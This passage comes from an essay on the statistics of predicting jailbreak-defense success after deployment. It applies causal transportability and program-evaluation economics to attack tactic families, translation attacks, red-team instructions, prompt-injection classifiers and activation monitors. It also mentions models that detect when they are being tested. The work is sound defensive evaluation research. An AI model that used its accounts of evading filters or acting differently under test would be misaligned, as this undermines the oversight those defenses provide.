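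The opposite mistake can happen when two teams label the same attacks differently. Many attacks combine tactics, such as a role-play that lasts for twenty turns. The tester might count these as role-play while the team that monitors real traffic counts them as persuasion. The mix would then appear to have shifted even if the attacks were identical, and reweighting would wrongly raise the forecast from 3.2% to 12.6%. Label counts can't show whether the attacks changed or only the labeling did, so somebody has to read a sample of the attacks.

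The remedy is to measure whatever does make attacks work and reweight by that. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if holding it fixed, along with the treatment, cuts every connection between the selection nodes and the outcome. A tester could record the length of the conversation, the language and the attacker's level of access as well as the attack's family. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Three families, four lengths, five languages and three levels of access make 180 combinations, so a test of 500 attacks would have fewer than three per combination on average.

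#### When the defense changes the mix

Attackers choose their tactics, and they may abandon those that a new defense blocks. Tactic family is then like the biological marker, something that the treatment affects, and the weights have to be the mix that attackers use once the defense is in place:

$$P^*(y\mid do(d))=\sum_t P(y\mid do(d),t)\,P^*(t\mid do(d)).$$

Suppose the attacks in a developer's logs from before the launch are 60% role-play, 30% encoding and 10% persuasion, the same mix as in the test. Reweighting by the logs then changes nothing, so the forecast is 3.2%. If attackers respond to the launch by moving to the target mix in the table, the true rate will be 12.6%. The logs were accurate, but they recorded $P^*(t)$ under the old defense. How far attackers move after a launch has to be measured.

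After the launch, a company can learn the new mix of attacks from its logs, but only if nothing else influences both which defense an account gets and which tactics its user tries. If the company applies its strict filter only to suspicious accounts, it would learn which tactics those users try, but other users may respond to the filter differently. It could avoid this problem by giving the filter to randomly chosen accounts. Pearl and Bareinboim mention such an experiment as a costlier option that needs weaker assumptions. With jailbreaks, the experiment would have its own weakness, because attackers can open several accounts and tell each other what works.

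#### When success itself works differently

All of these formulas take each family's success rate from the test, which is valid only if no selection node points to $y$. If something other than the mix changes how often a persuasion attack succeeds, the 20% in the table is wrong for the target, and no choice of weights will correct it.

The developer can then only measure success in the target itself, with the defense running. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect that can be found this way "trivially transportable", because the original experiment contributes nothing. A developer cannot use this method to learn before release whether a defense will hold.

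Even this can fail if a hidden factor influences both the defense and the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two models that can't be told apart with any available data. A jailbreak version could have half of all accounts suspicious and the strict filter on for exactly those accounts. On the test side, an attack in either model succeeds only when the filter setting doesn't match the account (on for an ordinary user, or off for a suspicious one). In the target, the first model has attacks succeed only when the setting matches, while the second has them always succeed. Since the setting always matches in practice, the target's logs contain only successes under either model. But if the company switched the filter on for everybody, attacks would succeed half of the time in the first model and every time in the second. No experiment on the test side would help, because the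 two models are identical there.

### Which differences a defender can rule out

A selection node on the defense itself doesn't prevent a result from carrying over. The defense may be on for every attack in the test but only for some customers after deployment, and this difference doesn't affect how well it works where it is on. Similarly, the result of a randomized trial can carry over between cities even if people in one are more eager to seek treatment.

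Developers can also rule out a change of model by testing exactly the version they release, with the same instructions and settings. Once they replace the model, there is a selection node on $y$ until somebody repeats the test. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied how much difference a replacement makes. Their defense was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before each prompt. For each of 23 models, they chose the best of 220 such examples and then tried it on other models from a collection of 82. They measured how similar two models were by comparing their replies to the same prompts.

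The defense became less effective as the models became less similar. Sharing a developer was a poor guide to similarity. With a judge that looked for refusal phrases, a defense borrowed from another model by the same developer reduced the attack success rate by 28.6 percentage points, no better than one borrowed from a random model. A defense borrowed from the model with the most similar behavior reduced it by 32.7 points. With a language model as judge, the advantage of choosing by behavior rather than developer shrank to about one point. The defense was also crude, cutting the models' rate of answering harmless prompts from 73% to 41% as measured by the refusal-phrase judge. These results may not apply to filters or safety training.

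Changing only the developer's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. Helm and colleagues gave one model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different sets of instructions and found that attacks succeeded between 22% and 80% of the time without a defense. But the choice of defense carried over well. When they optimized a defense for each of 21 configurations, they got the same example for ten of them, and defenses borrowed from other configurations beat randomly chosen examples on 91% of the configurations. So the finding that one defense is better than another may carry over even when the success rate doesn't.

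In the same study, Helm and colleagues compared a new model's replies to just five prompts with those of models already tested. By combining this comparison with other estimates, they predicted the new model's attack success rate with an average error of about 11 percentage points. This method can pick out an unusually vulnerable model, but it is far too imprecise for a system whose attack success rate is near 1%.

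The judge is part of the mechanism too, because it determines which replies count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that evidence for a judge's accuracy may not hold after someone replaces the language model inside it. Matching success rates from the old and new judges aren't enough, since the judges may disagree about which replies succeeded. A tester who saves the replies can easily fix this problem by having one fixed judge score both sets.

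A fixed judge can still be wrong about what attackers want. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that favors long replies. If there are no human ratings to check it against, judging more replies gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A poorly chosen list of requests can also lead to an estimate of the wrong quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that found success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They argue that many of the supposedly forbidden requests weren't harmful, so the figure was a poor measure of real violations of the rules.

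Differences between the attackers in the test and future attackers are the hardest to rule out. A tester can record how many attempts a red team made and how long it worked, but can't ensure that future attackers will be equally skilled or patient. Skill surely affects success within a tactic family, so it has to be in the diagram, with a selection node pointing to it. To reweight by skill, the tester has to measure it in the test and estimate it in the target, and attackers have no reason to help with that estimate.

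A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use creates another selection node on $y$, which is hard to observe from outside the model. Making test prompts resemble real traffic reduces the risk, but it is difficult to show that the model detects no remaining difference.

### Does the diagram assume what it is meant to show?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still say that it doesn't help. The transport formula requires each family to have the same success rate in the target as in the test, and the developer wanted to know whether that would be true.

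Philosophers of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises it against economists who predict a policy's effects by reweighting the results of a trial. Their formula is the one in the age example, though Khosrowi doesn't discuss Pearl and Bareinboim. Reweighting corrects for differences in how common something is, but not for differences in its effects. For instance, extra lessons might help students in one school system but hurt them in another because other students there look down on anyone who needs them. Adjusting for the number of students who take extra lessons would then make the prediction worse.

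Khosrowi puts the point in a simple equation. Let a student's outcome be

$$Y=c+bX+gWX+v,$$

where $X$ is the policy, $W$ is a variable that changes its effect, such as extra lessons, and $v$ covers everything else. The effect of one more unit of $X$ is $b+gW$. Even if $b$ is the same in both places, adjusting for $W$ gives the right answer only if $g$ is also the same. The cleanest way to learn $g$ in the new place is an experiment that varies both $X$ and $W$ there, but that experiment would reveal the effect of the policy directly, and nobody would need the original trial. Adjusting for some proxy that is easier to observe doesn't escape the circle either, because one would have to know that the proxy is related to $g$ in the same way in both places.

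Predicting how people will respond to a policy is hardest when the policy is new. Before mosquito nets are distributed in a region, no data from that region can show whether people will hang them over their beds or use them for fishing. Similarly, before a developer releases a defense, no data can show how attackers who have never encountered it will respond.

Pearl and Bareinboim concede much of this. They write that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, and that their method depends on the analyst knowing, at least roughly, where two populations may differ. They reply that anyone who carries a result from one place to another relies on such knowledge anyway. They add that putting it in a diagram lets other people see and criticize it, and shows how far the conclusion depends on the parts nobody knows.

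This reply doesn't remove the circularity, but it is still a good one for jailbreaks. A developer who quotes 3.2% as the expected success rate in use is in effect assuming a diagram with no relevant selection nodes, which is a stronger assumption than any of those above. Once that assumption is explicit, a critic can name the missing node and ask for evidence.

Some of that evidence can be gathered without already knowing the result in the new setting. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking local people how they would use the nets. A developer could ask experienced attackers which tactics they would try next, although the attackers might be mistaken or have reasons to mislead.

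Khosrowi also discusses a method by the philosopher Daniel Steel, which compares two populations only at a bottleneck, a late stage that every effect has to pass through. Steel's example is the mold toxin aflatoxin B1, which causes liver cancer in several animal species. To judge whether it does so in humans, researchers could compare only the last steps of the process. Another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts that this avoided the circle. For jailbreaks, the obvious bottleneck is the reply, because every tactic has to end in a harmful answer, which an output filter can read. The developer then needs to assume only that the filter recognizes harmful answers equally well whichever tactic produced them. This assumption is narrower than one about every tactic, and testers can check it on harmful text from any source. It fails if attackers get the model to disguise its answers.

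A developer who can't defend an exact assumption can still get a range from a looser one. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops methods for bounding a classifier's performance in a new setting, using data from other settings and a causal diagram. For the three-family example, the bounds can be calculated by hand. If the success rates for each family carry over but the target mix is unknown, the overall rate must be between 1% and 20%. If the mix is known but the persuasion rate could be anything from 20% to 40%, the overall rate is between 12.6% and 24.6%. With the same known mix, if the developer could tolerate 15% overall, the defense would be acceptable as long as persuasion succeeds no more than 24% of the time, which is a much more specific claim to test than that the defense will hold.

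## How the choice of test attacks biases the forecast

All the forecasts above take a family's success rate from the attacks in the test. The people who chose those attacks may have had reasons related to how well the attacks work. Economists face the same problem when they try a social program in a few towns and use the results to predict its effect in the rest of the country. In one case, they had enough trials to check such a prediction against later results.

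### When a sample gives an unbiased forecast

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, consider a government that has tried job training in one place and wants to know what it would achieve in another. Each person has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, what they would earn with training, and $Y(0)$, what they would earn without it. Write $X$ for the person's measured characteristics, such as education and past earnings, and $D$ for the place where they live. The condition, which the paper calls "unconfounded location", is

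$$D\perp \big(Y(0),Y(1)\big)\mid X,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among people with the same measured characteristics, those in one place must not differ systematically from those in the other in what they would earn, with or without training. If the first trial assigned training at random and external overlap also holds, researchers can average the effect for each value of $X$ over the new population, as in the age example.

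Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, uses a weaker version called external unconfoundedness:

$$D\perp \big(Y(1)-Y(0)\big)\mid X.$$

Being in the sample now only has to be unrelated to the program's effect. People in one place can earn more than similar people elsewhere, as long as training raises earnings equally in both places. In a post on Allcott's work, the World Bank explains the condition as requiring that no unobserved factor both influences the effect and differs between the sample and the wider population.

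None of these economists wrote about jailbreaks, so applying their conditions to attacks extends their work. The strongest defense that Bayoumi and colleagues tried on Qwen lowered the success rate of fixed prompts by 24.3 percentage points, to 9.7%. Under Allcott's condition, the defense would lower the success rate of real attacks by the same amount. If real attacks succeed 60% of the time on the undefended model, 35.7% would still succeed on the defended one. To expect a 9.7% success rate for real attacks, a developer would have to assume that the success rate under the defense is unrelated to whether an attack was in the test.

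Hotz and colleagues also warn about "macro-effects", the effects of variables that have the same value for everyone in a place. If everyone in the trial lived in a farming economy, we can't learn how the program would work in a city by reweighting individuals. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, examined 166 replications of a natural experiment on family size and work, and found that accounting for characteristics of the setting reduced prediction errors more than accounting for characteristics of individuals.

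### The 111 energy trials

Allcott studied an energy-saving program in which the American company Opower mailed households a two-page letter. The letter compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gave tips for saving energy. By February 2013 the program had covered 8.6 million households in 111 randomized trials at 58 utilities. The letter was much the same everywhere, so differences in it probably explain little of the variation in results.

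In the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used their data to predict the average effect in the next 101 trials, adjusting for characteristics such as home size and heating type. Reweighting the households gave a prediction of about 1.67%, and a linear model gave about 1.92%. The true average was 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. Errors of that size would overstate the first-year savings of a national program by $560 million to $920 million.

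The linear model did worse mainly because it adjusted for electric heating. Homes with electric heating saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more of them, so the model raised its prediction while the true effect was falling. Predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

Allcott found several reasons why the early sites were unusual. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the program worked, and their customers responded less. Many utilities also started with heavy users, who have more electricity to save, and each further trial at the same utility saved an average of 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. Utility size worked in the opposite direction, because large utilities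 were more likely to join but tend to serve cities, where people are less likely to know their neighbors and the letters seem to have had less effect.

Very little of the selection between utilities was deliberate, because neither Opower nor the utilities knew at first where the letters would work best. The utilities' measured characteristics explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

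Ten replications didn't remove the bias because the sites had not joined at random. A forecast from a single site is right only if the effect there equals the effect in the target. With many sites, individual differences can average out, so the forecast needs only the weaker condition

$$\mathrm{E}[\tau_s\mid \text{in the sample}]=\mathrm{E}[\tau_s\mid \text{not in the sample}],$$

where $\tau_s$ is the effect at site $s$ for people with given characteristics. Adding sites reduces the random error, but if the sites join for reasons connected to $\tau_s$, the two averages differ however many there are. Allcott checked how well the first sites to join predicted the average of all 111. They didn't come close to the accuracy of randomly chosen sites until only the last 10 to 30 were missing. Adjusting for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. It helped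 after that, but random sampling still did better.

### More results or better explanations

Economists disagree about how much collecting more trials helps. Deaton and Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that repeated success is little guide to the next case unless researchers know why the treatment works. In an example they borrow from Bertrand Russell, a chicken learns from long experience that the farmer brings food every morning, until he wrings its neck on Christmas morning. The chicken did not know why the farmer fed it, and a randomized trial would also have led it to expect food that day.

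Deaton and Cartwright do think that some results carry over for good reasons. Programs that pay parents to send their children to school and to clinics have worked in many countries. Such a program needs parents who want the money and don't strongly object to schooling or vaccination, and nearby schools and clinics with enough staff. Deaton and Cartwright call conditions like these support factors. These factors are common, so it is unsurprising that the programs have worked, and anyone who knows them can also predict where the programs will fail.

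On the other side, Allcott quotes the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who recommended in 2010 that because any one study is narrow, researchers should gather more evidence until a general picture emerges. In *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009), Imbens defends economists' efforts to get the right answer for the people they studied and to say clearly which population it covers. In *Comments On* (2018), a response to Deaton and Cartwright, he credits this movement with making empirical economics far more credible than it was before the mid-1980s, and worries that their criticism could reverse the gains.

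The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Deaton and Cartwright wrote that they were "not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them", and in *Reflections on RCTs* (2018) they complained that some commentators had seriously misrepresented them. The statistician Stephen Senn rejects much of what they say about randomization, but in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018) he writes that he much preferred their section on generalizing results.

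Allcott's data give some support to each side. Ten careful replications led to a bad forecast, as Deaton and Cartwright would expect. But Allcott also estimated the effect at a site without using a randomized control group, and those estimates were less accurate than ones extrapolated from randomized trials at other sites. So giving up careful measurement for a more representative sample would have made the forecast worse.

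For jailbreak benchmarks, Imbens' position suggests running each evaluation carefully, stating which attacks it covers, and adding evaluations that differ from the existing ones. Deaton and Cartwright's position suggests finding out why a defense stops an attack. For example, a filter that blocks every encoded request in a benchmark might be decoding the text and recognizing the harmful request, or blocking anything that looks strange. These explanations lead to different forecasts for a new encoding. Another thousand encoded attacks from the same benchmark wouldn't distinguish them, but sending the filter some strange but harmless text would do so with almost no effort.

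### Which way the bias goes

Let $r(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against the defense, and let $s(a)$ be the chance that it ends up in the test. Both averages below are over the target distribution $Q$. The success rate in the test is

$$R_P=\frac{\mathrm{E}_Q[s\,r]}{\mathrm{E}_Q[s]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_P-R_Q=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_Q(s,r)}{\mathrm{E}_Q[s]}.$$

The bias therefore has the same sign as the covariance between an attack's effectiveness and its chance of being in the test. The test overstates how often real attacks will succeed if effective attacks are more likely to be included, and understates it if they are less likely to be.

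Most published attacks became known because they beat earlier models. If attacks that worked on an old model tend to work on a new one, the covariance between an attack's being published and its success rate is positive, and a test on published attacks overestimates the average success rate of all possible attacks. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, of which ten succeed 20% of the time against the new defense and 90 succeed 1% of the time. Researchers publish eight of the strong attacks and nine of the weak ones. A test on the published attacks gives a success rate of 9.9%, while attackers who chose at random from all 100 would succeed 2.9% of the time. But real attackers don't choose at random, and if they all copied the strong attacks, they would succeed 20% of the time and the same test would underestimate their success.

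The bias also changes direction if the test attacks worked only because of a flaw that later models don't have. Nearly every new model would score well on a benchmark made up of such attacks.

Defenders can read the published attacks too, which pushes the covariance down. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Fable 5 bypass reported in June 2026, so a test that included that technique today would count it as a success for the defense. If published attacks succeed 1% of the time and equally common unpublished ones succeed 15% of the time, a test of published attacks would give a rate of 1% when the true rate is 8%. Reweighting can't correct this error, because the unpublished attacks had no chance of being in the test and external overlap fails. The size of the bias depends on the developer. Some developers evidently don't defend against every public jailbreak, since the one FAR.AI tried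 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro still worked.

### Attacks from a narrow group of authors

The people who write attacks for research have unusual skills and resources. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The review left out fixed prompt templates, which are closer to what ordinary users copy and paste. Few ordinary users run an automated search, so a test full of such attacks is probably harsher than everyday misuse. It can still omit things that everyday users do, such as writing in Swahili.

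Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this kind of omission the threat-model coverage gap. Benchmark designers decide in advance which harms, attacks and settings to include, and most benchmarks come from English-speaking teams in a few countries. Automated attackers now find more weaknesses on such benchmarks than human red teams do, and at lower cost, but searching a benchmark more thoroughly doesn't reveal what it leaves out.

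Gaikwad gives precedents from other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics, because criminals exploited faulty installations and careless procedures instead. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

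To check for a similar gap in a language model, Gaikwad translated 75 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent all versions to Llama-3.1-8B. The English versions drew no unsafe replies, while the translations drew 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. A tester with only the English result could have said, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below 3.9%. That bound would have been correct for English requests, but the rate for the other languages was more than twice the bound.

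The experiment is small. It used machine translations and a small classifier to judge the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Gaikwad's significance test also treats the 375 attempts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The results show a gap in one open model, but they are weak evidence of its size and no evidence about commercial systems.

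Gaikwad accepts that developers will learn about harms that testing missed and fix them after release, but he points out that public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so the same harms may be missing there. He says he would be proved wrong if, for example, an automated attacker working from an English-centered list still found harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators did.

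### What the red team was told to look for

Selection also happens while people write the attacks. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote them for three types of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They had the same AI attacker write 100 attacks for each version and sent every attack to five open models. After discarding failed runs, they had 20,812 results.

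| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which changed them by a factor of 1.31. The main patterns recurred when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks, and also when it was the target.

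The evidence is weaker for the last two rows. The researchers assigned the type of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could explain the results in those rows. And the attackers were AI systems, which may respond to instructions differently from people.

Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest open model in the study, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the attacker was told to seek physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when told to seek one specific and severe harm. This is probably because broad instructions let the attacker settle for a harm that the model is less well protected against. Two red teams could therefore report very different success rates for the same model if one was told to look for the worst outcomes and the other could look for anything harmful.

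Everyone in an exercise usually gets the same instructions, so instructions resemble the macro-effects that Hotz and colleagues describe. A red team working another thousand hours under the same instructions gets a more precise estimate of what those instructions produce. To learn how much the instructions matter, a developer needs several teams with different instructions. At a minimum, the developer could publish the instructions, since readers can't otherwise tell which harms the team had no reason to look for.

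### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared the words in the prompts, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and the other used a language model to compare their meaning. By both methods, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (about 0.18 to 0.19) as to the user queries (about 0.06).

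Using both benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. They were about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic by a separate measure of distance, and Kaur concludes that they cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of adversarial prompts.

Lists of forbidden requests can be expected to differ from everyday questions, and comparing the two can't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. The benchmarks could be far from ordinary use but close to what attackers send, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Even with such a collection, similar wording wouldn't guarantee similar success rates, so the distance alone wouldn't show whether the benchmarks bias the forecast upward or downward.

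A test can be harsher than real traffic on average and still miss the main danger. Suppose that most people who misuse a model simply ask for what they want, some copy published attacks, and a few have methods of their own. The numbers here are invented:

| Kind of attempt | Share of test | Share of target | Success rate | Adds to target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised request | 0% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07 points |
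| Published attack | 100% | 25% | 3% | 0.75 points |
| Unpublished attack | 0% | 5% | 30% | 1.50 points |
| All attempts | 100% | 100% | | **2.3%** |

The test gives a 3% success rate, higher than the true 2.3%, so a developer could correctly call it conservative. But about two-thirds of the successful attempts use methods the test never included. If unpublished attacks rise from 5% to 10% of attempts and undisguised requests fall to 65%, the true rate becomes 3.8% and the test underestimates it.

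### Reducing the bias

Hotz and colleagues offer a partial check, using data from four job-training trials in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore. None of the control groups received training, so their earnings should have matched across sites after adjustment for measured characteristics. The adjustment worked fairly well for women who had been employed in the previous year and less well for those who hadn't, which suggests that the women in the second group differed across sites in ways the data didn't record.

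A developer with a sample of real attacks could do the same by running both those and the test attacks on the undefended model. If role-play attacks from the two sources succeed at different rates on that model, they differ in a way the label "role-play" doesn't capture. Matching rates would be weaker evidence that the attacks are alike. Allcott notes that such a check is neither necessary nor sufficient for external unconfoundedness, and that it was uninformative in the energy trials, where electricity use without the letters depended largely on the weather.

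Allcott also suggests that researchers define the target population and report how their sample differs from it, make a special effort to recruit reluctant participants, or choose sites at random. For jailbreaks, recruiting reluctant participants would mean paying skilled attackers who don't normally publish or enter competitions. A tester with a catalog of 400 attacks could draw 40 at random instead of taking the 40 with the highest published success rates. In the energy data, random sampling improved the forecast even with a fairly small number of sites. But it removes the bias only for the population being sampled, and a catalog can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

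## What can be inferred about kinds of attack missing from the test

A developer has no data on attacks invented after the test. To forecast how well the defense will hold against them, the developer can allow for anything those attacks might do, which gives a wide range of possible results, or rely on an argument that new attacks will resemble old ones.

### Why reweighting doesn't help

Allcott writes the condition of external overlap as

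$$0<\Pr(D=1\mid X=x)<1,$$

where $D=1$ means that a person is in the sample and $x$ is any set of characteristics found in the target. The left-hand inequality is the important one here, because a kind of attack that had no chance of being in the test violates it.

Allcott describes a medical case in which this condition failed. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation for hardening of the main artery in the neck. They admitted only surgeons and hospitals that had experience with the operation and low death rates. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Data from a wider set of hospitals later showed significantly higher death rates outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some of those patients. Hospitals with high death rates had no chance of being in the trials, so no reweighting of the trial hospitals could have predicted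 the higher death rates elsewhere.

A tactic family missing from the test has no measured success rate to reweight. If the developer drops it and scales up the other families' shares to total 100%, they implicitly assume that the missing family succeeds as often as the others do on average.

*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) points out that collecting more variables doesn't solve the problem either. Its example is a program in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to groups of young adults. Recipients did 337 more hours of vocational training than the control group, and reweighting the sample to resemble the rest of the region cut the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the trial had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so even a perfect measure of motivation wouldn't show how the grants would affect people too unmotivated to apply.

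Epidemiologists also call overlap "positivity", and *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common ways to proceed without it. Researchers can restrict the target to the cases that the study covers, which leaves the original question unanswered. They can also ignore the variable that lacks overlap, which is safe only if that variable has little effect on the result. Tactic family usually has a large effect, as it did for the filter that Xu and colleagues tested. The 2023 paper proposes a third option, which is to fill the gap with a model built from outside knowledge. For jailbreaks, that would mean a theory of why the defense works.

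### A range that allows for any new attack

Let $\pi$ be the share of future attacks that belong to families missing from the test, $u$ their unknown success rate, and $r$ the success rate of all other attacks. Then

$$R_Q=(1-\pi)\,r+\pi u.$$

Since $u$ must be between 0 and 1,

$$(1-\pi)\,r\;\le\;R_Q\;\le\;(1-\pi)\,r+\pi.$$

The economist Charles Manski made such bounds a standard tool. In the three-family example, the reweighted forecast was 12.6%. If 10% of future attacks are of unseen kinds, the overall rate is between 11.3% and 21.3%.

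The width of the range is always $\pi$, however many prompts the test contained. With $\pi$ at 10%, even if the developer improves the defense until no known attack ever succeeds, the range is still 0% to 10%, and the worst case has only halved. The test can't measure $\pi$ either. Old logs may show how quickly new families appeared, but not how widely the next one will spread. If $\pi$ is 50%, the range for the original defense is 6.3% to 56.3%.

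A developer who ignores the missing families and forecasts $r$ is off by $\pi(u-r)$. Huang splits the bias similarly, into the share of cases omitted and how much omitting them changes the effect, and suggests asking how unusual the omitted cases would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If the developer in the example can tolerate an overall success rate of 15%, unseen attacks could succeed up to 36.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as known ones, before the overall rate exceeded that limit.

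Families with only a few test attacks fall between the well-tested families and the missing ones. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides a target population into well-represented, underrepresented and unrepresented groups, and uses ordinary reweighting only for the well-represented group. If a test contains five independent attacks from one family and all fail, the upper bound on that family's success rate is 45%, which is hardly better than having no data.

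Huang also suggests using existing data as a check, by leaving out a group that the study covers and seeing how wrong the forecast becomes. In the three-family example, a developer who left out gradual persuasion would forecast 1.5% instead of 12.6%.

### What held-out tests measure

A developer can do the same with a defense by excluding some attacks from its design and training, then using them only for testing. What the result means depends on how the developer chooses those attacks.

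The easiest way to make a test set is to hold back a random selection of prompts. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a classifier on prompts built from templates to recognize prompt injection, an attack closely related to jailbreaking. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the training pool held back for testing, but 70% of those held-back prompts began with the same 50 characters as a prompt in the training data. The test therefore showed that the classifier recognized more examples of what it had already seen.

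Akhi then held out whole types of attack, mainly encoded text and instructions split into pieces. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that labeling every prompt malicious would have scored. The classifier caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. So even a classifier's average performance on unseen types of attack can be a poor predictor of its performance on any one type.

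Adding 24 examples of the two types to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi also tested the retrained classifier on new encodings of both malicious and harmless content. It caught 96% of the malicious prompts, up from 23% before retraining, but correctly passed only 9% of the harmless ones, down from 92%. It had apparently learned to treat encoded text as an attack, because its training data contained no harmless encoded examples. A held-out test made up only of attacks would have missed the drop in accuracy on harmless prompts.

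Holding a whole dataset out of training tests whether a defense depends on the habits of the people who compiled each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of harmless prompts, jailbreaks, injections and other malicious requests, and trained monitors on the internal activations of four models. The score was the chance that a monitor rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 99.6% in an ordinary test and 91.2% when the monitor was tested on a dataset held out of its training. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

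A likely reason is that most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a monitor could classify a prompt correctly by recognizing its source. Another classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that depended on particular datasets, performance barely changed, so he doesn't claim that those features caused the gap. The results for single datasets were also erratic. On a held-out dataset aimed at AI agents, the Llama monitor caught 98.9% of the attacks and the monitor for a small Qwen model caught none.

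Researchers can also write new prompts for the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on public benchmarks and on 145 new prompts. The filter that scored best on the benchmarks fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new prompts, while the most stable one lost 6.5 points. All the new prompts used professional framing, such as presenting a request as part of somebody's job, so the result may depend heavily on that one tactic.

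Training a defense on earlier attacks and testing it on later ones comes closest to what happens after a release. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The later months still contained many older jailbreaks, so it probably missed a larger share of the new ones. The data are partly simulated, since the researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 methods with different harmful requests and sampled them according to votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. The study covers only single messages written by people, and attackers have had far more automated help since 2023, so detectors may decline at a different rate today.

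### Counting families instead of prompts

Suppose a developer holds out ten families, runs a thousand prompts from each, and no family breaks the defense. The test is large for those ten families, but the sample size for predicting whether the next family will break the defense is only ten. The zero-failure formula then gives a 95% upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 26\%$ on the chance that it will, the same as for ten failed red-team campaigns. Running more prompts from the same families doesn't increase that sample size, but it helps the developer decide whether a particular family broke the defense. That decision needs a definition in advance, such as success on more than 5% of the family's prompts.

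| Held-out families, none of which broke the defense | Upper bound for the next family |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers trained it four times, each time leaving out one of four attack families, and it caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family. Each test contained about a thousand attacks, so the result for each family is precise. But if we count families instead of attacks, there are only four results, and the chance that a fifth family would break the detector could still be as high as 53%.

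The calculation for leave-one-out tests is also approximate. Each round trains a slightly different detector, and the rounds share most of their training data, so the results aren't independent. Developers usually train the released version on all the families, so no held-out test of that exact version exists.

#### What has to be true of the next family

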